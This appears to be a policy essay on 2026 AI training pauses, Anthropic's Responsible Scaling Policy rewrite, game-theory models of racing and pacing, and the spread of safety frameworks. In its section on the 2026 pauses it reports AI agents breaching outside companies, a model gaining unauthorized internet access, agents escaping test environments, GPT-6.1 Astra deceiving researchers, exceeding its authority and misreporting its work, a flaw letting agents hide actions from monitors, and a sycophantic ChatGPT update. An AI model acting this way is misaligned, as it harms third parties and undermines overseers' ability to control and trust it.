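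AI could do some of the safety research. Greenblatt imagined one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that makes it ten times faster. Beyond the two calendar years, this adds 11 years of work, 2 from the first year and 9 from the second. If practical difficulties waste half of that, between five and six years remain, mostly from the faster AI. The faster AI would be capable enough to sabotage the research, so the company would first need a safety case for it.

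One reply is to accept a lower standard. Greenblatt agreed that companies could more plausibly argue for a risk of 5%, but he thought even this would probably require SL5 security. He also doubted that failing to make the argument would change a company's plans much. Another reply is that incomplete safety cases are still useful. When Anthropic wrote a report in May 2025 to show that it met its ASL-3 standard, gathering the evidence exposed the weakest parts of its defenses. An employee who worked on the report found that colleagues later hesitated to loosen safeguards because they would have to explain the change in the next update.

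Greenblatt's premise that companies rarely spoke of slowing down is out of date. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic postponed it. But these delays lasted days or weeks, and he expected that companies would have to wait many years for a high-assurance case. His prediction that competitive companies would accept only short delays has held up so far.

Like Karnofsky, he thought a relatively responsible company might do better to continue than to wait, and he expected leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about their own.

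### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented attempt to turn such judgments into company rules. GovAI recounts that the September 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's head of training encouraged that reading by saying in an interview that the company should pause in such a case and concentrate on safety and security. But Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

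The policy changed how the company worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI filters that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to make them work, and the safety staff could cite a public commitment when asking for that cooperation. The company activated the safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

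The policy was much less successful as an alarm. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments. But when its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. A company will struggle to persuade others to stop at a threshold if it doesn't know whether it has crossed that threshold itself.

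ASL-4 posed a bigger problem because people inside Anthropic understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The employee who led the policy's rewrite saw no plausible way to build such defenses in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something close to a pause.

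This affected the company's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have triggered a very damaging pause, so the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. The same employee thought that Anthropic had made no unreasonable calls but admitted to having felt the pressure personally. That is a serious concern for any system in which a company assesses its own models.

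Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the implied promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but nonbinding goals, and to grading its progress publicly. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to document how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation.

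Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. They argued that by withdrawing its promise as the levels with expensive requirements came closer, Anthropic gave everyone a reason to discount similar promises from other companies. Supporters of the change thought an abrupt revision at the last moment would have sent a worse signal than an open one in February.

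Anthropic could also have kept the old policy and publicly invoked the exception when the time came. Defenders of the rewrite thought this would have alarmed nobody and taught other developers that they could drop inconvenient commitments. They conceded that version 3.0 doesn't force a company to write good reports, but they were counting on employees who care about safety and outsiders who compare different companies' reports. At least one critic was more disappointed by Anthropic's passivity about regulation. If a company can't keep the risk low by itself, it has even more reason to fight for laws that bind everyone.

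The argument about distorted assessments is persuasive, but it is at least as good a reason for Anthropic to have kept its commitment to pause in place and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company considered outside review too new to rely on that heavily, and suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest were hard to find. Anthropic no longer has a clear promise to pause, so outsiders can't check whether it has broken one.

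### The pauses of 2026

The employee who led the rewriting also predicted that no frontier company would significantly slow down alone because of a policy like this. OpenAI paused training within six months, but because of an accident. Altman said that the July breach had forced the company to stop, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

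Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google breached outside organizations in connection with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, ETV Bharat reported, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

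OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. During the pause, teams of AI agents tested the company's defenses and found previously unknown weaknesses, including ways out of their closed environments. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on October 23, so for three weeks a rival deciding whether to match the pause might not have known it was over.

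The restriction applied to OpenAI's most capable models and didn't stop its business. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, while its frontier training was on hold. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), published on September 29, dates their launch to the week before.

By then the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar reported that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

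This is better evidence of a working safety process than any of the training pauses. The model was close to release and would have been a major improvement on its predecessor, but OpenAI gave it up because of how it behaved in the company's own tests. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17. It has never released GPT-6.1.

Anthropic's delay was different again because the company denied that an incident had caused it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior and that a thief would need to copy it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that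 Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may lose less ground than that, since it can keep improving its methods and existing models during the pause. It had also been a public company for only 11 days, and its new shareholders may object to a longer delay.

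| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Did a rival slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents broke into outside companies in July | Training aimed at new releases; the largest planned run | Safety work, with more resources | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Anthropic paused some training, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic, summer | Models breached three organizations | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused, after its own incident |
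| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | No known response |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A model gained unauthorized internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Security tests; launches of other models | 11 days | No known response |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Release of that model | Work on frontier models, after October 1 | Permanent; GPT-6.2 followed in seven weeks | No known response |
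| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | Sale of current models; safety and security work | At least six weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra during the delay |

The companies' pauses overlapped in the summer, but each company was dealing with its own accidents rather than coordinating with the others. OpenAI later said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

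Anthropic's delay somewhat supports the case for version 3.0. The company postponed an expensive project even though it no longer had a general promise to pause. But the decision rested on its leaders' judgment, and outsiders could not have demanded it. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he did not say in that passage what would convince it.

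### A few worried people in an unwilling company

All of this assumes that a company's leaders want to be careful. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers what is possible when they don't. He distinguishes three kinds of company: one that waits for a proper safety case, one that is reasonable but in a hurry, and one that is both hurried and unreasonable. In the third, he imagines ten employees who are seriously worried about misaligned AI, while the company as a whole says it cares about the problem but does little about it.

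The ten employees can't delay a release. Anything they do has to be cheap, use little computing power and make almost no extra work for colleagues, or the company will reverse it. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially by collecting evidence that the company's models are dangerous, installing simple safeguards and doing alignment research. Some of that research may be useful at other companies too.

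If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten of them are 1% of the total. Shlegeris assumed that they might get about 3% of the computing power, since managers would have other reasons to approve some of their requests. For instance, monitoring how employees use a model also helps with ordinary security. If watching everything took 20% extra computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does, the group could watch only about 15% of the activity, even if it gave up its other projects. It would have to pick the riskiest uses to check. Outside researchers can help by developing safeguards that work with so little computing power, and having them ready before the ten people need them.

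The main objection is that Shlegeris overestimates how much influence such people have. Some safety researchers have left leading companies and publicly criticized the companies' attitude to risk, and by one account none of those who left in protest thought staying was a realistic option. If managers see the group as a nuisance, even a safeguard that needs few resources may be hard to install.

The disagreement matters to anyone deciding where to work. If the ten people can install safeguards, the first few are extremely valuable, and a resignation in protest could remove most of a company's protection against misaligned AI. One more person makes much less difference at a company that already employs many people who would do the same work. A worried employee can test the optimistic view by proposing a safeguard that takes almost no money or effort. If the company refuses even that, probably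 only outside pressure will help.

### How failure shows

A threshold that changes just as a model approaches it is a clear warning sign. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra came close to the "critical" level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had both reached that level when OpenAI released them in November with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

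This doesn't prove bad faith, because people who write a threshold years in advance may put it in the wrong place, and a capable model can be safer than its label suggests if the filters work. It helps to read the old rules and ask whether they would have allowed the release. Anthropic makes this fairly easy, because its list of policy versions includes marked-up comparisons for most revisions, though not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so a reader who knows only the February text may already be wrong about what the company has promised.

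Assessments can fail even if the rules stay the same. If a company's models keep approaching a threshold but its staff never conclude that one has crossed it, they may be avoiding that conclusion because of its consequences. A Roadmap can also fail if the company makes a goal easier whenever it is about to miss it. If safety reviews have never delayed a run or changed a product, there is reason to doubt that they work.

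It also matters who finds the problems. If journalists or victims regularly learn of incidents before the developer discloses them, the company's own account of its safety is incomplete. Anthropic discovered its models' breaches by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

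Fixes also need checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the fixes when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in October, three weeks after training had restarted.

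## Predicting what rivals do when one company slows down

When one company slows down, its rivals can slow down too or use the time to get ahead. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of which is more likely, because most of them followed the companies' own accidents. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematical models of a race and an experiment in which people, and later language models, competed for points.

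### How a lead limits caution

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, companies that put more effort into safety move more slowly, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. The simplest case has two companies that know each other's capabilities.

The lead, Δ, is the leader's head start divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety takes six months and the leader is three months ahead, Δ is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second company can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Winning is worth more whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay in front can't choose a safety level above Δ/e.

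With a three-month lead over a rival that cares only about winning (enmity e = 1), the leader's highest safety level is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety. With a six-month lead, it can do so even against a rival with e = 1. But if the leader spends half of a three-month lead over that same rival on a pause that makes its system no safer, the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

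Knowing more about a rival's capabilities can make companies less careful. Suppose two companies don't know their own capabilities or each other's, and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere within a range as wide as the capability a company would give up to be completely safe. With e = 1, each company's best choice is a safety level of 0.5. If they can see each other's capabilities, they cut more corners when they are close together. The average lead is a third of the range, so the average safety level drops to about 0.33.

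The companies in this model make one choice and can't revise it. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the model therefore leaves out whether a company would notice its rival's restraint and respond to it.

### When slowing down is worth the risk

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely: each developer trusts the others to cooperate, expects a large benefit from joint caution, would lose little if it alone were cautious, would gain little from exploiting the others' caution, and expects a bad result if everyone races.

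*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game that can be used to put numbers on these conditions. Two players each run an imaginary company. In every round, each chooses between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Each earns 1 point if both play Safe and 2 points if both play Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds.

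The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split the points if they are level. A winner may then have a setback and lose all its points. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser always keeps its points. If each player sticks to one choice throughout, their expected scores are as follows.

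| Maximum risk | Both play Safe | Both play Unsafe | Playing Unsafe against Safe | Playing Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the rival will exploit any restraint. At 60%, each player does best by matching its rival's choice. A player should choose Safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too, because it loses 21.8 points by being cautious alone and 10.4 by exploiting a cautious rival. At 90%, it needs to be only 3% confident.

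By these scores, whether a safety rule would help the players depends on the maximum risk. Below about 13%, both earn more when both play Unsafe, so forcing them to play Safe makes them worse off. Between 13% and 51%, each does better by playing Unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both played Safe. A rule is most useful in this range because no promise between the players would be believable without one. From 51% to 92%, a credible assurance that the other player will play Safe could be enough. Above 92%, Safe is always the better choice, so neither player needs a rule.

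Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier race of this kind in *To regulate or not*. They warned that regulating every race might not have the intended effect, because private and common interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing. For long races, they found conditions in which society would benefit from more risk-taking. However, the 13% threshold counts only the players' own points, so a rule would be justified at a lower risk if a setback also harmed people outside the race.

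### What people and language models chose

Real players can change their choices between rounds, for example by copying each other or by starting aggressively and then calming down. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also modeled a population in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model and repeated the game with language models. The table compares the theory's predictions with how often people and five of the language models chose Unsafe. The figures for people start at the second round.

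| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People reacted to the risk far less than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, paid £2 per 100 points, and analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. They had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would affect how often they played Unsafe, but they found neither effect. They later added a 10% treatment and found only slightly more Unsafe play there.

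The rival's last move was a better guide to what people did. Among players who had just played Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe as when the rival had just played Safe. People tended to match each other's restraint as well as their recklessness. But the experimenters hadn't planned this analysis in advance. In their planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

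The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. A simpler version, which assumed that being behind had the same effect whatever the players had just done, gave a slight effect in the opposite direction. Falling behind could plausibly make a company reckless, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

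The game is also milder than the race it represents, because a setback hurts only the winner, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI company could ruin its rivals too. The players were strangers with a few pounds at stake, and unlike AI companies, they saw each other's choices after every round.

The language models differed widely from one another. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people.

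These models are poor stand-ins for a company's managers. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected scores correctly only 17% of the time. The newer models may well make fewer of these errors, but their choices depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

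### Two firms that can change speed at any time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models slowing down more realistically. Its two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to a full race (1), and can see each other's progress. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. Pacing means both firms develop at the speed of safety research, so they stay level with it and face no risk.

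The result depends on five quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the firms' top speed | 0.5 |
| α | How fast a firm's profit grows from its own progress at top speed | 2 |
| β | How fast a firm's profit shrinks from its rival's progress at top speed | 1 |
| r | Discount rate, or how quickly later profits lose value to the firm | 3 |
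| Effective hazard | Rate of disaster while racing, converted to a single constant rate | 0.9 |

The risk of disaster may grow as the firms get further ahead of safety. The effective hazard expresses this changing risk as a single constant rate. If the risk stayed at that rate, racing from a start level with safety would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the real, changing risk.

Each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β if both firms race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth and exposes both firms to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the added growth, each firm would do better by racing, so permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own).

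Now suppose the rival will race regardless, and the leading firm considers pacing until the rival catches up. The rival's progress harms the leader equally either way. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and avoids the hazard for a while, so pacing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. In the example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

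| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing by both firms is not |

A company's restraint can change the outcome most in the middle zone, where each firm wants to do what the other does. The zone is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress is more damaging. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, both companies are in the middle zone. But the statements required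 no sacrifice, and a company that intended to race regardless might say the same.

In this example, the hazard is 0.9, the leader starts level with safety, and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces at half speed while the rival races, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's total payoff, measured relative to its initial rate of profit, then depends on what the rival does next.

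| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader races from the start, and so does its rival | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows down, but the rival races on after catching up | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, and both firms pace after the rival catches up | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows down, it loses 1.5% if the rival exploits the delay and gains 7% if the rival slows down too. A leader that cared only about its average payoff should therefore slow down if it saw at least a 17% chance that the rival would do the same. But if it is sure the rival will keep racing, it will race too, and both firms will end up worse off than they could have been.

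A lower hazard changes the result even within the middle zone. At a hazard of 0.6, two firms that start level would both gain by pacing together. But a leader that was 0.1 ahead would prefer to race even if it knew its rival would slow down too, because it would lose more by letting the rival catch up than it would gain from the added safety. With this lead, it would be willing to slow down only if the hazard were above about 0.7. A lead gives a company time to be careful, as Karnofsky's plan assumes, but it also makes pacing with a rival less attractive.

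The outcome also depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety at the start. If they are already well ahead, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the gap is large enough, the leader may decide that it would lose too much by waiting, and so race forever, even under conditions where pacing would have worked if the firms had begun earlier.

It may seem odd that more danger makes restraint easier. Two firms that race forever under a constant hazard will eventually suffer a disaster, but if the hazard is low, the profits they expect before then outweigh it for them. A mildly dangerous race can therefore be the hardest one to slow down. (The firms in the model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find pacing easier to sustain.)

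Faster safety progress also helps, because firms give up less growth when they pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1.0 to 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, firms could not sustain pacing if g were 0.5, but a g of 0.8 would rule out both firms racing.

### When rivals notice late

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. But a company may develop a model internally for months before outsiders learn how capable it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this monitoring lag by assuming that a model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn money, only after a fixed delay.

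In the middle zone, the firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other is caught racing. The lag in detection weakens this threat. A firm that secretly races throughout a lag of length L gains a lead of (1 − g) × L, which its rival can't erase because neither firm can exceed top speed. If the lag is long enough, that lead is worth more to the firm than continued pacing by both.

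In the example, permanent pacing is worth 0.4. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

(1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first part covers the time before the rival reacts, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing can last only if cheating is worth no more than 0.4, and this limit determines the longest lag the firms can tolerate.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
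|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any length |

When the race's danger level is below 0.5, pacing isn't an equilibrium even if firms detect cheating immediately. At 1.0 or above, a firm has no reason to cheat, so the detection delay doesn't matter. Between those values, pacing can remain an equilibrium with a longer delay if the race is more dangerous.

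These figures shouldn't be read as fractions of a year, because a discount rate of 3 per year would mean a company values a profit one year away at only 5% of the same profit today. If the company discounts later profits at a more ordinary 10% a year, one unit of time in the example is 30 years and a lag of 0.20 is about six years. But then a firm's own progress raises its profits by less than 7% a year, which is far too slow for the AI industry. The model can't combine an ordinary discount rate with very fast growth, because profits that grew that way forever would have infinite value. It shows how danger and secrecy interact, but not how many weeks of secrecy an agreement between AI companies could withstand.

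The model also assumes that only deployed systems can cause a disaster. OpenAI's July breach involved an unreleased model, so this assumption is clearly too simple. If internal models are dangerous, secret racing puts the cheater at risk earlier, which makes it less tempting. But a company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more tempting.

A lag in seeing what a rival does can also hide that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* examines two firms that can stop developing but can never start again. Even if each immediately sees the other stop, rivalry tends to take them further than a firm without an advancing competitor would go. In one example, that firm would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two rivals might continue to about 3.5. They wouldn't go further, because a firm that stopped there could count on its rival to see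 this and stop too.

If news of a stop arrives late, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues to grow. When the average delay is too long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each prefers to go second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. If real companies are as slow to announce a pause as OpenAI was to announce that it had resumed training, a rival that would have matched the pause may carry on.

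The result also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that the other might never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may both stop at once or never stop, and if it is weak, an endless race between two reasonable firms becomes very unlikely. Faster news doesn't always help. When suspicion is moderate, modestly faster news can encourage each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, when it would otherwise have stopped unconditionally. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news travels fast enough. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than none for a while, although this depends on firms calculating as precisely as those in the model.

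### More companies, disputed risks and faster safety research

There are more than two frontier companies, which changes the effect of one slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the danger depends only on the most capable firm. A second-place company that slows down therefore loses ground without making anyone safer, unless its example changes what the leader does. If three companies are level and two slow down while the third races, the hazard is the same as if all three had raced. The model may be too pessimistic. If every developer adds its own risk, for example because any of their systems could escape, a second-place company does reduce the total risk by slowing down.

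Having more firms doesn't necessarily make restraint impossible. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will stop at a certain point applies to any number of firms. The last firm still developing would choose to stop on its own. The firm before it knows this, so it can stop too, and so on back to the first. This requires every firm to see each stop immediately and to trust that all the others are following the same reasoning. Experiments with language models don't help much with this question. In those by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, but the payoffs and instructions also changed.

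The second assumption is that both firms know the risk and agree on it. Suppose one puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, with the cutoffs still at 0.5 and 1.0. The second firm will race whatever the first does. If the first firm realizes this, it will race too, because 0.9 is below the 1.0 cutoff at which pacing alone makes sense. A single skeptical company can therefore keep everyone racing, even if its rivals think the danger is more than twice as great. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests show how easily such a disagreement can arise. A company that wants its rivals to match its slowdown may do more good by convincing the most skeptical one of the risk than by slowing down further.

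The last assumption, that firms can't affect the speed of safety progress, is probably the least realistic, because companies do a lot of the safety research themselves. Suppose a company slows down, moves staff to safety work and publishes the results, and this raises g from 0.5 to 0.6. The cutoffs then fall to 0.4 and 0.8. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, and the company has changed its rival's incentives as well as its own.

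But slowing down could have the opposite effect if, as Anthropic argued in 2023, safety researchers need the newest models. If g falls to 0.4, the cutoffs rise to 0.6 and 1.2. At a hazard of 0.55, the firms could have sustained pacing before the slowdown but can't afterwards. A company that pauses can find out which case applies by recording what its safety researchers finish, how much of that work rivals can use, and which projects need a more capable model to continue.

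## Getting other companies to adopt safety practices

Companies that won't pause when a rival does may still copy its safety practices, because many practices are cheap and some make money. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which one company's better safeguards give its competitors a reason to improve theirs. It also hoped that the best practices would eventually become industry standards or inform laws.

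The phrase covers at least five mechanisms, which involve staff, customers, published methods, regulators and public comparison. They don't all spread the same practices.

### Why a rival might copy

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some prefer a careful employer, so a company with a poor reputation for safety may have to improve or pay more. Little direct evidence supports this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. After Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone, an employee wrote an essay about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter objected that many people had based career decisions on that promise, and the employee replied that he had seen few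 specific examples.

Customers pay for reliability, so they can make a company work on a fault quickly. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them excessively, and Altman promised fixes within days. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, tested the repaired version in May and found the results "extremely weird". Customers only press for fixes to faults they notice and mind. Someone who buys an AI model to write software gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to make a weapon.

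Published safety methods are easier for other companies to adopt, mainly because those companies can skip much of the research. Anthropic reports that some other companies have installed classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons misuse. But a company that copied OpenAI's monitoring might still need about as much extra computing power to run it as OpenAI does.

Regulators can require what one company has shown to be feasible. Stelling and colleagues point out that one developer's commitment is evidence that such commitments are practical. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to publish safety frameworks. Regulators could eventually require expensive practices too, but a company has to demonstrate them first. Anthropic could demonstrate its classifiers, but it rewrote its policy partly because it couldn't demonstrate protection against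 the most capable states.

Finally, companies dislike looking worse than their rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, grades them in a regular index. Its chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). He noted that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after showing little interest at first. That suggests they care about their grades, but a company can often improve a grade by publishing a better document without changing its practices.

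None of the five does much to get other companies to adopt a costly delay. A company that holds back a model for three months gives its rivals three months to win its customers and perhaps hire its impatient researchers. It can publish its reasons, but a rival that copied the delay would lose at least as much.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-known success of the race to the top. Anthropic says its own framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". Most other companies took much longer to adopt one.

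| Company | First published framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | At least 33 |

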